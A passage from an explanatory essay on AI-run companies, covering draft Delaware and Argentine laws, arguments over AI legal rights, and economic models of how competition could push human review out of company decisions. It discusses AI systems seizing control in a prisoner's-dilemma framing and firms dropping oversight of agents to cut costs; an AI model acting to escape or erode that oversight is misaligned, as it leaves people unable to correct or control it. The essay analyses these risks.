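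A direct safety rule might be cheaper than any of these. If the law required kettles to be tested before sale, an honest shop would pay $20,000 for the test and could keep the rest of its money for its business. A payment company could help enforce the rule by refusing to process sales without a certificate. The rule wouldn't compensate the victims of the remaining 1% of fires, and regulators can write such rules only for dangers they already know about. For kettles, they could also require insurance, which would cost much less once the shop had proved that it tested them.

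## Proposed laws for AI-run companies in Delaware and Argentina

Officials in Delaware and Argentina drafted laws for AI-run companies in 2026, and neither appears to have passed. Delaware's draft would create a type of company that must have an AI manager and exactly one owner, and would allow it only in a supervised trial. Argentina's draft would replace the country's entire company law, and only a few of its 277 articles deal with automation. The text is more conventional than President Milei's descriptions of it, which have attracted most of the attention.

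### Delaware's artificial intelligence company

Delaware's plan is a 36-page draft bill dated 2 June, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (Delaware House of Representatives, 2026). The bill's number and sponsor are left blank, so nobody seems to have introduced it by then. In mid-July, after the legislature's regular session had ended, Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez still described it as a proposal. It is unclear whether anyone has introduced it since, and supporters would probably have to start again with the new legislature in January 2027. Because the bill imposes a tax, they would need three-fifths of the members of each house to pass it.

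The new entity is an artificial intelligence company (AIC). It has one member, which may be a person or a Delaware company but not another AIC. The member receives the profits, can read every record, can change the agent's training and can dissolve the company at any time. The manager must be an AI agent that works "without routine human supervision or intervention". If the AIC loses its agent, the member must run the business directly and appoint another agent within 30 days.

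An AIC dissolves as soon as it has no member, whereas an ordinary Delaware LLC has at least 90 days to find one. A founder therefore couldn't use Bayern's method of setting up a company and walking away. The ban on AICs owning AICs also blocks the simplest version of his paired companies. But an ordinary LLC can be an AIC's member, and the draft doesn't stop another AIC from owning that LLC. To block such an arrangement, officials would have to notice it when they reviewed the application.

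The agent would have slightly less power than the plan's supporters suggest. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez write that an AIC can sue at its agent's direction, but under section 81-702 only the member can start a lawsuit in the company's name. The agent can, however, decide on its own to pay profits to the member.

### Capital and the owner's shield

An AIC must stay "adequately capitalized", which section 81-102 defines by five conditions:

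- It can continue as a going concern.
- It has enough capital for the businesses it is in.
- It can pay its debts on time.
- Its assets exceed its liabilities by more than a minimum amount.
- It holds at least that amount in cash or safe short-term securities.

Delaware's Secretary of State would set the minimum, which the draft doesn't specify. If it were $75,000, a business like Andon Market, which had about $62,000 left in September, would need at least $13,000 more from its member. The AIC couldn't pay out profits if doing so would make it fail the test, and a member who knowingly accepted such a payment would have to return it.

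In exchange, the member gets stronger protection from liability than most owners have. Under section 81-303, she isn't liable for the AIC's debts just because she owns it. If the AIC was adequately capitalized when it caused the harm, a victim also can't hold her liable by arguing that the company was merely her instrument or acted as her agent. She loses this protection if she used the AIC for fraud or a "willful" violation of the law. The draft's definition of "willful" includes violations that a person should have known about.

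She is also liable if she lets the AIC do business that she knew, or should have known, was outside its stated purpose. If an AIC is registered to sell greeting cards and its agent starts selling kettles, a member who never looks at the records could be liable because she should have known. This gives members less reason to stay ignorant, although a founder could reduce the risk of liability by registering a broader purpose.

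The capital rules might undo much of the liability shield. The member must add money whenever the AIC needs it to stay adequately capitalized, and section 81-403 lets creditors enforce that duty. Suppose an AIC has $200,000 in cash, no debts and a required minimum of $100,000, and a customer wins a $1 million judgment against it. The AIC would then need more than $1.1 million in assets to meet the capital requirement. Under a literal reading of the draft, the member would have to contribute over $900,000, which is close to full owner liability. A judge might reject this reading because it conflicts with section 81-303, but the customer's lawyer would have good reason to argue for it.

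Even if the customer won that argument, the member might not have the money to pay. Section 81-102 allows a person to be a member, but only entities can apply for the trial, so every member would be a company with its own limited liability. An applicant must prove that it is adequately capitalized when it applies, but after that only the AIC has to stay adequately capitalized, so the company that owns it could later pay out its own money.

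The test also measures debts better than risks. A fire that hasn't happened usually isn't a liability, so an AIC selling untested kettles could pass most of the test with very little money. In the earlier example, testing the kettles paid for itself under strict liability only when the shop had more than $500,000. A low minimum would therefore do little to change an agent's behaviour, unless officials demanded more capital from risky sellers under the requirement that a company have enough for its business.

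### Presumed knowledge and signed records

Section 81-103 deals with how to prove what an AI knew. Courts would presume that the agent and the AIC know any fact the agent "possesses, retains, or can derive" from its structure, abilities and training. They would also presume that the agent intended its acts and any consequences an ordinarily prudent person could foresee.

The presumption of knowledge could be very harsh. A language model's training data might include a recall notice for an obscure brand of kettle, which nobody would expect a human shopkeeper to remember. The AIC could try to rebut the presumption by showing that the model gives the wrong answer when asked about the brand, but it would be hard to show that no prompt could have produced the right one.

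The presumption of intent goes further than ordinary negligence law because it treats a foreseeable accident as something the agent meant to cause. It would help a victim who had to prove intent in a civil lawsuit, but prosecutors probably couldn't use it the same way. In *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979), the US Supreme Court ruled that a judge may not tell jurors that the law presumes people intend the ordinary consequences of their acts, because the state has to prove intent.

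Section 81-301 requires the agent to document every action in a signed record, and an electronic mark counts as a signature. The trial's rules define records to include everything the agent receives as input or produces as output. The owner must keep records made in the ordinary course of business for at least two years after the trial, so a court could compare the information the agent received with what it did. But no rule requires anyone to read the records while the business is running.

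### The testing program

An AIC could operate only in a regulatory sandbox, a trial in which a government relaxes some rules for a few businesses. A committee would decide which applicants to admit. Its ten voting members would be the Secretary of State, the Attorney General, the Chief Justice, the chair of the state's AI Commission, two lawyers, two AI specialists and two people chosen by the Secretary. The Secretary, currently Patibanda-Sanchez, would also chair the committee and run the program, so an advocate of the plan would have considerable influence over who takes part.

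Applicants can ask for exemptions from particular laws and licensing rules, but the agency in charge of each rule can refuse. Criminal law, consumer protection law and civil damages still apply. An AIC can't be a bank or have the word "bank" in its name.

Each applicant must swear that it can terminate its agent at the end of the test, or earlier if officials suspend it. It must also describe how it would quickly stop the agent from doing anything unauthorised. The committee must judge whether the plan is sufficient, but nobody has to test whether the agent can be stopped. Such assurances can be wrong, as when Knight Capital's staff vouched for its controls before its software failed. A live demonstration before admission, and another after any major change to the agent, would be better evidence than an oath.

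As written, the trial would exclude a shop like Andon Market. An AIC may test its business only with a "counterparty", which the draft defines as an entity, and individuals aren't entities. An AIC could therefore sell kettles to a hotel but not to a tourist. This may be a drafting mistake, since the draft also requires AICs to tell counterparties how to complain about consumer protection violations. If it is deliberate, it would protect consumers from dealing directly with AICs, though a faulty kettle sold to a hotel could still injure a guest.

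Each test could last up to 24 months, and the whole program up to 30. The law would expire 36 months after enactment unless legislators extended it. Officials could take up to six months to start the program. If they took all six, a 30-month program would end when the law expired. The committee's final report isn't due until six months after the last test, so legislators might have to decide on an extension before seeing it.

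Courts would have little say over the program. The committee's decisions to admit, reject or remove a business would be final, and its rules would be exempt from the state's usual procedures for regulations. The program's administrator could suspend a business immediately and order its AIC dissolved if there were reasonable grounds to think the business was breaking the law or harming Delaware's residents. The business could appeal to the committee but not to a court. The administrator could therefore stop a dangerous AIC quickly, but neighbours and competitors would have no obvious way to challenge a careless decision to admit a business.

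Outside the program's own procedures, the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, could dissolve an AIC at the request of a creditor, the Secretary of State or the Attorney General. The grounds in Section 81-601 include too little capital, unlawful activity and 30 days without an agent. The court could also choose a milder remedy.

### What Argentina's draft permits

The Argentine executive's draft *Ley General de Sociedades*, dated 28 May 2026, has separate provisions for "automated companies" and DAO companies. Milei's phrase "non-human corporation" obscures this distinction.

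Under article 14, any type of company can be an automated company if autonomous algorithms or AI agents carry out its business and its ordinary operation needs no human workers. It must declare this in its bylaws and include the word "Automatizada" in its name. It is liable with its own assets for harm its systems cause, as a company normally would be.

Argentina's proposed law would not let an AI own a company. Article 1 requires "one or more persons" to commit contributions, article 10 requires the bylaws to identify the owners, and the provisions on automation do not make an AI a person. Milei has said that human shareholders are optional, which is true only in the sense that a company can own another company. The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026) therefore overstates the proposal when it describes AI agents that own a company with no shareholders.

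Article 14 is also about workers rather than managers, and it doesn't make an AI eligible to serve as an administrator, the Argentine equivalent of a director. Article 11 requires the main types of company to publish the names of the people or companies on their administrative body. The Next Web cites legal commentary that a director who configures or supervises an AI system remains answerable for what it does. An automated company therefore appears to be an ordinary company that has no staff and whose administrators may leave most of their decisions to software.

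The DAO company, in articles 258 to 265, is closer to an AI-run firm. It can operate with total or partial autonomy under a "protocol". This means the technical and governance rules that determine how the company works, whatever technology it uses, a definition that seems broad enough to cover an AI agent. The company's shares can be tokens, and its software must link each one to an identified holder.

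A DAO company might at first exist without an identifiable owner, though article 1 would still be an argument against this. The founding document doesn't have to list any owners, and the promoter, who signs it and registers the company, doesn't have to be one. If the software isn't running at registration, the company has up to six months to get the system for identifying holders working. If it misses that deadline, it can lose its registration.

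Article 260 requires human legal representatives but not human administrators. A representative signs for the company in matters that need a human, and may have no role in deciding what to sign. Article 257 makes representatives liable for deliberate harm, abuse of their powers, and breaches of the law, the bylaws or their instructions. A representative who signed a harmful but lawful contract on the software's orders would probably not be liable, while one who refused might be liable for disobeying. This gives representatives a poor incentive if they are meant to act as a safeguard.

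Accounts of the promoter's liability also differ. The Next Web's subheading says that under the bill a company needs a human "on the hook for its debts", while the article describes unlimited liability for obligations at formation. Article 262 supports only the narrower version. Suppose a promoter owes a lawyer $5,000 for setting up a DAO company. She is personally liable until the company is registered and takes over the debt. If a kettle sold by the company starts a fire a year later, she owes nothing as promoter. The text also calls the promoter a "person" rather than a "human person", so the promoter could perhaps be a company.

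The draft lets owners choose how much capital to put in and has no equivalent of Delaware's continuing cash test. A victim could ask a court to hold the company's owners or controllers liable if they had used it to break the law or frustrate other people's rights. Under article 3, the victim wouldn't have to prove that the owners or controllers meant to cause harm, but courts would have to apply this exception narrowly.

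Article 264 would also bar officials from inspecting, without a court order, any part of a DAO company's software protocol that intellectual property or trade secret law protects. That might well include an AI agent's prompt and model, the parts an investigator would most want to see.

### The government's retreat and a rival bill

The Argentine government has already backed away from the idea of a company with no responsible person. Federico Sturzenegger, the deregulation minister, defended the plan in the Senate on 24 June, arguing that there was no reason to think such companies would be less safe (Ybarra 2026, *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas*). The committee then set the bill aside for some weeks and returned to it on 11 August (Ybarra 2026, *Senado*).

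On 19 August, Patricia Bullrich, who leads the governing party's senators, announced that automated companies would need someone responsible for them. iProfesional's *El Gobierno dio marcha atrás con las sociedades automatizadas sin participación humana* (2026) calls this a radical change and quotes her promise of "concrete, physical, human" control. But she also said the administrative body should include at least one *legal* person able to control automated systems. A company is a legal person, so unless the final wording specifies a human, one automated company might be able to supervise another.

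Senators had not settled that wording, and a full Senate vote was at least three weeks away. El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026) reported the next day that the bill was still in committee, and there seem to be no reports of a vote since.

A rival bill in Argentina's lower house, the *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana*, has clearer rules on responsibility. It would still allow automated companies with limited liability, but each would need a human compliance officer, living in Argentina, who is responsible for the lawful operation of its software and for the company's obligations to workers, customers and the tax authority. Only one deputy, Marcela Pagano, has signed the bill.

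If the post stayed vacant for more than 30 days, the company's administrators, and any owners who tolerated the vacancy, would become personally liable for obligations that arose during it. Larger or riskier companies would need insurance, and all automated companies would have to keep records of important automated decisions. People who governed or profited from an anonymously operated DAO would face unlimited liability.

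Pagano's bill makes it much harder to run a company for which nobody is responsible, but article 21 gives the compliance officer no power to stop the software. A sensible candidate would demand that power before taking the job, but a desperate or dishonest one might accept a fee without it and hope that nothing went wrong.

The table compares the Delaware draft with the two forms in the Argentine government's original text.

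| | Delaware AIC | Argentine automated company | Argentine DAO company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | One member, which must be a company during the trial | At least one person or company | Identified holders of shares or tokens |
| Manager | An AI agent | Administrators, who may use AI | The protocol may decide, and a human representative signs |
| Capital | Minimum set by the Secretary of State, partly in cash | Owners choose | Owners choose |
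| Liability | The company, plus the member's duty to add capital | The company, or its owners if they misuse it | The company, or its representative for misconduct |
| Shutdown | The member, the program's officials or a court | The owners, or a court if its main activity is criminal | As for other companies, or if the protocol permanently fails |

### The case for giving AI-run firms a legal form

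Supporters in both places argue that a legal form gives victims someone they can identify and sue. An AIC would have to disclose its owner's contact details and registration number before dealing with anyone, and would need a registered agent with a staffed office in Delaware to accept court papers. This would clearly help people harmed by an anonymous program, but it would add less for those harmed by a shop like Andon Market, which already has an ordinary company behind it. The people who are hardest to sue are also the least likely to apply for the new legal form, as with the special forms for DAOs.

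The argument about capital is stronger, at least for Delaware. An ordinary Delaware company can start with almost no capital, while an AIC's owner has to keep money in the business for as long as it operates. Argentina's draft makes the company liable but doesn't ensure that it can pay.

Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez warn that AI-run companies will otherwise move offshore, which is plausible for online services. But an owner can already let an agent run an ordinary LLC, without the AIC's capital test, signed records or presumed intent, as long as she remains legally in charge. She would need something in return for accepting the AIC's terms, and exemptions from licensing rules may be worth more to her than the liability shield. The trial might then attract businesses that want to avoid particular rules, and its results might not apply to AI-run firms in general.

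In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein make the more radical argument that some future AI systems should be able to own property, make contracts and sue in their own right, because this would make people safer. They mean systems that are as capable as people but have goals that people don't want them to have.

Their argument starts from a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off with peace. People might attack an AI by shutting it down, and the AI might attack by seizing control. Suppose each side gets 3 points if neither attacks and 1 point if both do. If only one attacks, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Attacking earns 5 points instead of 3 if the other side is peaceful, and 1 instead of 0 if the other side attacks, so both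 sides attack.

Trade could change this. If peaceful trade gives each side another point a year, three years of peace are worth 6 points, which is more than the 5 from a surprise attack. Salib and Goldstein compare this to how trade between countries can make war less attractive. But the AI needs legal rights for trade to work. It has little reason to accept payment if anyone can take the money away, or to work before it is paid if it can't enforce the contract.

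In this example, peace becomes possible but not certain, because a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking first. The benefit of trade also depends on people having something the AI would buy. If the AI could eventually produce everything more cheaply itself, it would have less reason to keep the peace, and by then it might own a lot of property. The argument is therefore stronger for a period when AI systems still depend on people than for a permanent arrangement.

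Neither draft would put this idea into practice. An AIC's property belongs to the company and its profits go to the member, who can retrain the agent or dissolve the business at any time. The agent therefore gains nothing for itself by keeping a bargain. The A-corp that Salib and Goldstein later proposed with Yonathan Arbel is closer to Delaware's plan, because identifiable humans must own it.

### The case against

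According to The Next Web, Yuval Noah Harari argues that removing an accountable human creates the kind of liability gap that company law is supposed to prevent. Milei had compared his plan to the Dutch East India Company. Harari replied that the company burned down the port of Jayakarta in 1619 and then ruled the region as a private empire. He warned that Buenos Aires could become a "new Batavia", after the city the Dutch built on the ruins.

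The history of the Dutch East India Company is evidence of the danger of a government chartering companies that do their harm elsewhere. It doesn't show that human directors keep companies honest, because the company had human directors. Argentina could collect fees and taxes from an online firm whose customers all live abroad, and those customers would have no vote on Argentine company law. A rule requiring the firm to have a responsible person in Buenos Aires might not help them much, because they would still have to find that person and sue from another country.

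Mustafa Suleyman, the chief executive of Microsoft AI, wrote that agents deserve no more legal standing than a laptop, and he wants developers to resist any illusion that their systems are quasi-persons with rights. His position directly challenges Salib and Goldstein, but it applies less to the two drafts, which leave ownership and legal personality with the company. Delaware's draft does define "person" to include an AI agent when it refers to the manager, but it uses the definition to place duties on the agent and doesn't give it any property. Suleyman could still reasonably worry that the wording would make it easier for later legislators to add rights.

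Argentine critics have focused more on practical consequences. *Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA* (Muñoz, 2026) lists objections about liability, state control, money laundering and jobs. The draft partly addresses laundering by requiring DAO companies to identify their token holders and, where money-laundering rules require registration, to have a human representative serve as compliance officer. The objection about state control has more support in the text, since article 2 prevents registries and other authorities from adding their own restrictions.

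Perfil's *Fuerte cruce entre Patricia Bullrich y Ricardo Nissen* (2026) reports that Bullrich and Nissen, a company law specialist, clashed over the bill. Its headline includes the charge, apparently Nissen's, that the reform exists "so that people with money have more money". Little in the government's draft counters this charge, since owners of an automated company would get limited liability with no minimum capital.

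Milei replied to Harari and Suleyman that a defined legal category would make AI-run entities easier to regulate, because officials could deal with a named structure instead of unaccountable software. He is right that a registry can help officials find a company. But article 14 includes no penalty of its own for failing to register as automated, and the label brings no obvious benefit, so an owner who wanted to avoid attention could leave "Automatizada" out of the company's name.

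## Why competition might push people out of company decisions

No AI-run business has yet done well enough to force its competitors to copy it. The argument that people will lose their place in company decisions is therefore about future agents, which may be much cheaper and better than the one at Andon Market. Owners would bring this about, even without wanting to, if each of them found that keeping people in charge cost more than it earned.

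### Why firms exist and what limits their size

In 1937, the economist Ronald Coase asked why companies exist when people could arrange all their work through separate deals in the market. A café owner could hire a different barista every morning and negotiate the price of each shift. But finding baristas, bargaining with them and checking their work would take up much of her day. Economists call these burdens transaction costs. If she employs one barista permanently, she makes one deal instead of hundreds.

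Organising work inside a firm has costs too. As a company grows, instructions get garbled, managers lose track of what is happening and some employees do as little as they can. In Coase's account, a firm grows until doing one more task itself costs as much as paying an outsider to do it. Hadfield and Koh point out that many of these problems come from human nature, since people communicate slowly and can't put everything they know into words. Agents can exchange information almost instantly, so an AI-run firm might keep growing well past the size at which a human-run one becomes unmanageable.

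But agents could also make outside deals cheaper. Suppose bookkeeping costs a shop $400 a month in-house and $500 from an accountant. If AI cuts the in-house cost to $100 and the accountant's price to $50, the shop will stop doing its own books and become a smaller firm. Coase's theory therefore doesn't predict whether AI will lead to a few giant companies or many tiny ones, but agents could make the decisions in either case.

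### Patel's fully automated firm

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects firms to become much larger. His essay *What fully automated firms will look like* (Patel, 2025), written with help from Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, describes companies staffed entirely by AIs that can do almost anything a person can. He is only 25% sure that this description is roughly right.

The main advantage he sees is copying. A company can spend years finding and training one excellent engineer. If the engineer is an AI, the company pays for the training once and can run as many copies as it has computers for. It could also copy a whole team whose members work well together. Human companies can't reproduce themselves like this because their habits and know-how are in their employees' heads.

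The copies could also share what they learn. Patel uses the example of Google, whose chief executive, Sundar Pichai, can't follow the work of 200,000 employees and depends on filtered reports. Patel imagines replacing Google's 30,000 middle managers with copies of an AI Pichai, which would review every code change and answer every customer. A central model, "mega-Sundar", would absorb everything the copies learned and direct them. He thinks Google might reasonably spend $100 billion a year on computing for that model alone, because a single good strategic decision could be worth billions.

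A person would struggle to supervise a company run entirely by AI agents. Suppose the agents make a million decisions a day and a reviewer needs one minute for each. She can review 480 in an eight-hour day, so the company would need more than 2,000 reviewers, and decisions would have to wait for them. A rival that skipped the reviews would be faster and spend less on wages.

Patel claims that a company made of copies would have no principal-agent problem among its staff. That seems too optimistic, given the dispute between Skyfall AI's agents over a website update. Even identical copies can have different instructions and see different information. Patel expects the problem between management and owners to get worse, because the central AI would know everything about the company and the shareholders would know almost nothing. He also doubts that one company would take over the whole economy.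 A very large firm's plans can drift from what customers want, and it needs profits and losses from a real market to correct them.

Copying would also help a firm's rivals. In *Transformative AI and Firms*, Chatterji, Rock and Talamàs note that any company a solo founder can build from AI workers will probably face competitors built the same way. Chatterji was OpenAI's chief economist when the paper appeared, though OpenAI didn't support the work. Patel expects firms to compete on private data and industry knowledge instead. If he is right, owners might gain little from replacing people once every firm had done it, but none could bring people back without losing ground to rivals.

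### Larger firms and the last word on decisions

Hadfield and Koh are more cautious than Patel, but they see several ways in which agents could favour large firms. An agent produces data as it works, and its developer can use that data to improve the agent, then copy the improvement to every other agent in the firm. A company with more agents would improve faster, which would lower its costs and win it more business.

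Agents might also help companies expand into new industries. People find it hard to manage a bakery and an insurer together because the businesses need different skills. An agent trained for one might be useful in the other, and agents could make the combined company easier to coordinate. In a 2023 model by Chen, Elliott and Koh, falling coordination costs can cause a sudden shift from many specialised firms to a few large ones that operate across many industries. Customers wouldn't necessarily be worse off, since a large firm may still face strong competition in each market.

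Their account of who should make the final decision matters more for human control. They describe a 2025 model by Zhong in which several decision makers handle a choice in turn, and each may correct an existing mistake or introduce a new one. The best order depends on each one's score:

Score = chance of correcting a mistake ÷ chance of introducing one

The decision maker with the highest score should go last. Suppose a human manager corrects 60% of the mistakes that reach her but spoils 3% of the good decisions, which gives her a score of 60/3, or 20. An AI agent corrects only 50% of mistakes but spoils just 1% of good decisions, so its score is 50. If 20% of decisions start out wrong and both review every decision, 7% end up wrong when the human goes last, but only 6.1% when the AI does. The company therefore makes fewer mistakes if it lets the AI overrule the manager, even though she catches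 more mistakes than the AI does.

As AI improves, the same manager could start adding more errors than she removes. If 98% of the decisions that reach her are already right, she corrects most of the remaining 2% but spoils 3% of the good ones, and the error rate rises from 2% to about 3.7%. A company would then want to remove her even if she worked for nothing. Hadfield and Koh cite a fact-checking experiment in which AI working alone did better than people and AI together. However, many business decisions don't have right answers the way fact-checking does. A company might also not count harm to other people as a mistake.

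### The review-cost test

A simple test can predict when competition will eliminate human review. Suppose having a person review a decision costs *c* and prevents an average loss of *L*, including harm to people outside the firm. The firm would bear a share *s* of that loss, and others would bear the rest.

- Reviewing pays for the firm if *sL* is greater than *c*.
- Reviewing benefits society if *L* is greater than *c*.

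Suppose an AI agent orders stock for a shop, and an employee's check of each order costs $3 and prevents an average of $10 in harm. The shop bears only 20% of that harm, because most injured customers never sue. The check saves the shop $2 but costs it $3, so the shop can gain $1 per order by dropping the check. Customers would then lose $8 per order, and society would lose a net $7.

A conscientious owner might keep the reviews and give up the dollar she could save on each order. But suppose her profit is 50 cents an order, and her rivals drop their reviews and cut prices by $1. If she kept the reviews, she would lose 50 cents on every order by matching their prices, or lose customers by not matching them.

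The table shows how the result changes. A review costs $3 in every row.

| Situation | Loss prevented (*L*) | Firm's share (*s*) | Extra that customers pay | Firm's benefit from review | Does the firm review? | Does society gain from review? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | $10 | 20% | $0 | $2 | No | Yes |
| Higher liability | $10 | 40% | $0 | $4 | Yes | Yes |
| Customers pay for human judgment | $10 | 20% | $1.50 | $3.50 | Yes | Yes |
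| More reliable AI | $2 | 20% | $0 | $0.40 | No | No |

The shop keeps the review if it is liable for more than 30% of the harm. As with the untested kettles, this works only if the shop has enough money or insurance to pay.

Customers can preserve human review by paying just over $1 extra per order, but only if they can tell whether a person examined the order. Otherwise a rival could advertise human judgment and pay someone to approve every order without examining it. Customers are also more likely to pay for their own safety than for their neighbours', so this solution is better suited to medical advice than to factory pollution.

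The last row shows that dropping human review isn't always a mistake. If the agent becomes reliable enough that a $3 review prevents only $2 of harm, the reviewer's time is better spent on other work.

Firms that can tell which decisions are risky can also have people review only those. Suppose one order in ten accounts for 90% of the $10 average harm per order, so reviewing a risky order prevents $90 of harm. The shop's 20% share is $18, so even in the starting example it would keep paying $3 to review each of those orders. This would still prevent most of the harm, at a tenth of the cost of reviewing every order. However, it is difficult to spot the risky orders in advance, particularly if the same agent decides which ones to pass to a person.

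The test works only if firms know how much harm a review prevents. They know exactly what a reviewer is paid, but they may have no data on the kinds of disaster they haven't yet had, so they will probably drop some reviews that would have saved more than they cost. The calculation also leaves out the value of having experienced staff who could take over if the agent failed.

### Why people might keep their place

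Much of what makes a company work is tacit knowledge, which its people can't easily explain. Chatterji and colleagues describe how engineers at Matsushita in 1985 couldn't get a home bread-making machine to knead dough properly, even after X-raying the dough. A software developer, Ikuko Tanaka, then spent months as an apprentice to a hotel's head baker and noticed how he stretched and twisted the dough. After another year of work, the machine could knead the same way.

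This kind of knowledge protects people only until someone extracts it. Once Tanaka had understood the baker's technique, Matsushita didn't need the baker to make each loaf. AI can also learn from examples without anyone writing down the rules, and its developer can copy what it has learned to other machines. People will probably keep their advantage longer in small or unusual businesses, where AI has few examples to learn from and collecting them would earn less money.

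Expert knowledge is scarce, so companies have traditionally had junior staff handle routine problems and pass the hard ones up to experts. Agents could take over the routine problems and leave the hard ones to people. But if agents know more than the experts, the hard problems may be the ones a company most wants agents to handle.

**Physical and regulatory bottlenecks.** A faster decision doesn't help much if the next step is slow. Suppose designing a drug takes two years and testing it takes seven. An AI that designs it in a day shortens the whole process by only 22%, and a company with human scientists can still compete. Licensing rules can also require a human to do a job, which would protect that job no matter how good the agents became.

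Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan argue more broadly in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026) that how fast people and organisations change will determine how fast AI has its effects. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they see a growing gap between its performance on tasks with easily checked answers, where it has advanced rapidly, and on open-ended work. In their tests, expert reviewers clearly rejected research papers by leading agents. Running a company falls between these two kinds of work, because profit is easy to measure but it may take years to show whether a decision was wise.

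*AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier essay by Narayanan and Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argued that safety-critical fields adopt innovations decades after they appear. This is a strong reason to doubt that AI will soon run hospitals. It is a weaker reason to doubt that AI will soon run online shops, where a bad decision does less harm and nobody needs permission to experiment.

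The main disagreement with Patel is about whether existing companies have to change. If they do, their habits and internal politics could slow the change. But new AI-run firms could replace them without persuading any human managers to give up power. Chatterji and colleagues note that start-ups have no old systems to replace, while large companies have better access to computing power and AI developers. Kapoor and colleagues also don't treat the bottlenecks as permanent, and want to find out whether drug testing, for example, could be made faster. Their argument therefore explains why people might keep control for longer better than it explains why they would keep it permanently.

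A hospital choosing a supplier may want to know a person there who can make an exception in an emergency. That kind of trust takes years to build, and a cheaper AI-run rival can't copy it. The political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* that even artificial general intelligence wouldn't necessarily lead to a "truly post-human bureaucracy". One reason to agree is that large organisations have to settle conflicts between people who want different things, and a more intelligent manager doesn't remove those conflicts. This applies less to a small online shop with one owner, which has far fewer of them.

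Hadfield and Koh warn that copies of the same agent tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose a company has 100 branches, and each manager has a 1% chance every year of signing a disastrous contract. Human managers who decide independently would sign about one such contract a year on average. If copies of one agent run all the branches and always err together, each year there is a 99% chance of no disastrous contracts and a 1% chance of 100. The average is the same, but 100 in one year might bankrupt a company that could survive one.

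A sensible owner would pay something to avoid that risk, perhaps by keeping some human managers or using several different models, but this may not help her compete. In 99 years out of 100, the company that relies on copies has no bad contracts and looks better managed, so it could drive the safer company out of business before its own disaster happens.

### How much authority firms give to agents

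Most firms in the OECD's data still don't use AI, though the share that do rose from 8.7% in 2023 to 20.2% in 2025, according to the World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026). Most of the evidence on how much authority companies give AI agents comes from surveys of companies already interested in AI, so it probably overstates how common delegation is.

The most detailed study, *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025), covers agents that people were using between April and November 2025. The researchers interviewed 20 development teams and surveyed the builders of 86 systems in use or on trial. They found that 68% of the agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 74% of the systems relied mainly on people to evaluate their work. Teams gave up some capability to keep their agents controllable. The researchers recruited largely through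 their own networks, and agents have improved a lot since then.

These results fit the review-cost test fairly well. About half of the agents served their company's own employees, so the company would bear most of the harm from those agents' mistakes and has a good reason to pay for review. Under the test, review should disappear sooner where most of the harm falls on outsiders, but the study doesn't report whether it did.

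Surveys give very different impressions of how much companies let AI agents do. In July, PYMNTS's *Companies Trust AI’s Advice but Not Its Actions* (2026) reported that every wholesale firm surveyed, 90% of retailers and 85% of construction firms let agents look things up but not act. In December, EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* (2026) reported that 41% of 1,754 senior business and government leaders said their organisations let agents make or approve material decisions. Only 6% had systems for monitoring most or all of their agents, detecting problems and recovering from them. The surveys covered different organisations and asked different questions, and a company with just one such agent in one department could answer yes to EY.

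Trust in agents doesn't seem to be rising steadily either. In *Share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes falls*, Plumb (2026) reports that the share of companies that let agents change live software without human review, or planned to within a year, fell from 75% in July to 56% in August. Such a large drop in a month may partly reflect who answered each survey. In *87% say their AI controls need to work better*, Pogorelec (2026) reports that by November over half of 3,600 decision makers said their AI could act on its own, though 87% saw a gap in how their organisations approved and controlled it.

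Companies' own rules are slowing agents down, as Kapoor and colleagues would expect. In a survey of 1,667 executives covered by EconoTimes' *IBM Survey Finds Few AI Executives Control Investment Decisions* (2026), 75% said that governance, risk or compliance had delayed AI-driven action. These delays add to the cost of review, so they may also give companies a reason to weaken the rules.

However, EY's *Organizations with connected AI agent controls more likely to report greater savings* (2026) found that organisations with fuller controls reported greater savings from agents, which suggests that supervision may sometimes pay for itself. EY also found that 99% of the organisations had at least one agent problem or near miss in the past year that needed intervention, so controls could save money by preventing expensive failures. But well-managed companies may be better at both controlling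 agents and saving money. EY also advises companies on managing AI, so it benefits if they believe that controls are profitable.

Nobody seems to have published measurements of whether companies that let agents make decisions are more productive than similar companies that don't. In the study by Pan and colleagues, 80% of builders gave higher productivity as a reason for using agents, and some teams said their agents finished tasks ten times faster than people. But a company can speed up one task without becoming more profitable, especially if its staff spend the time saved checking the results. There also seems to be no direct evidence that agents have made firms larger or smaller.

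The boldest claims about firm size are forecasts. Chatterji and colleagues mention that Sam Altman has speculated that one person could soon run a company worth $1 billion, though he is chief executive of OpenAI, which sells the technology such a person would need. In *Looking back from 2041*, an imagined history on the Effective Altruism Forum, the first corporations without human workers appear in 2032, mostly as gimmicks. Many later companies in the story have human boards and some human staff but effectively no human managers. Andon Market already has an AI manager and human staff, but it doesn't have to compete to survive.

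## How people could lose control of the economy while still owning it

A company might stop checking its AI agents' decisions because its rivals have stopped, but its shareholders would still own it. If every company did this, people would own the whole economy but make very few of its decisions. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that the economy might then stop serving people, even if no AI system tried to seize power. Critics reply that owners have little to fear as long as the profits are theirs. Both sides mostly assume that AI will be able to do nearly all the work. They disagree about what an owner's legal rights would still be worth.

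### The argument step by step

Kulveit and colleagues make six claims:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People keep these systems on course partly through deliberate acts, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because the systems can't run without human work and thought.
3. As AI replaces that work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
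4. Where these systems already reward harmful behaviour, AI will pursue the rewards more effectively than people did.
5. Trouble spreads from one system to another, for example when a rich company pays for a change in the law that makes it richer.
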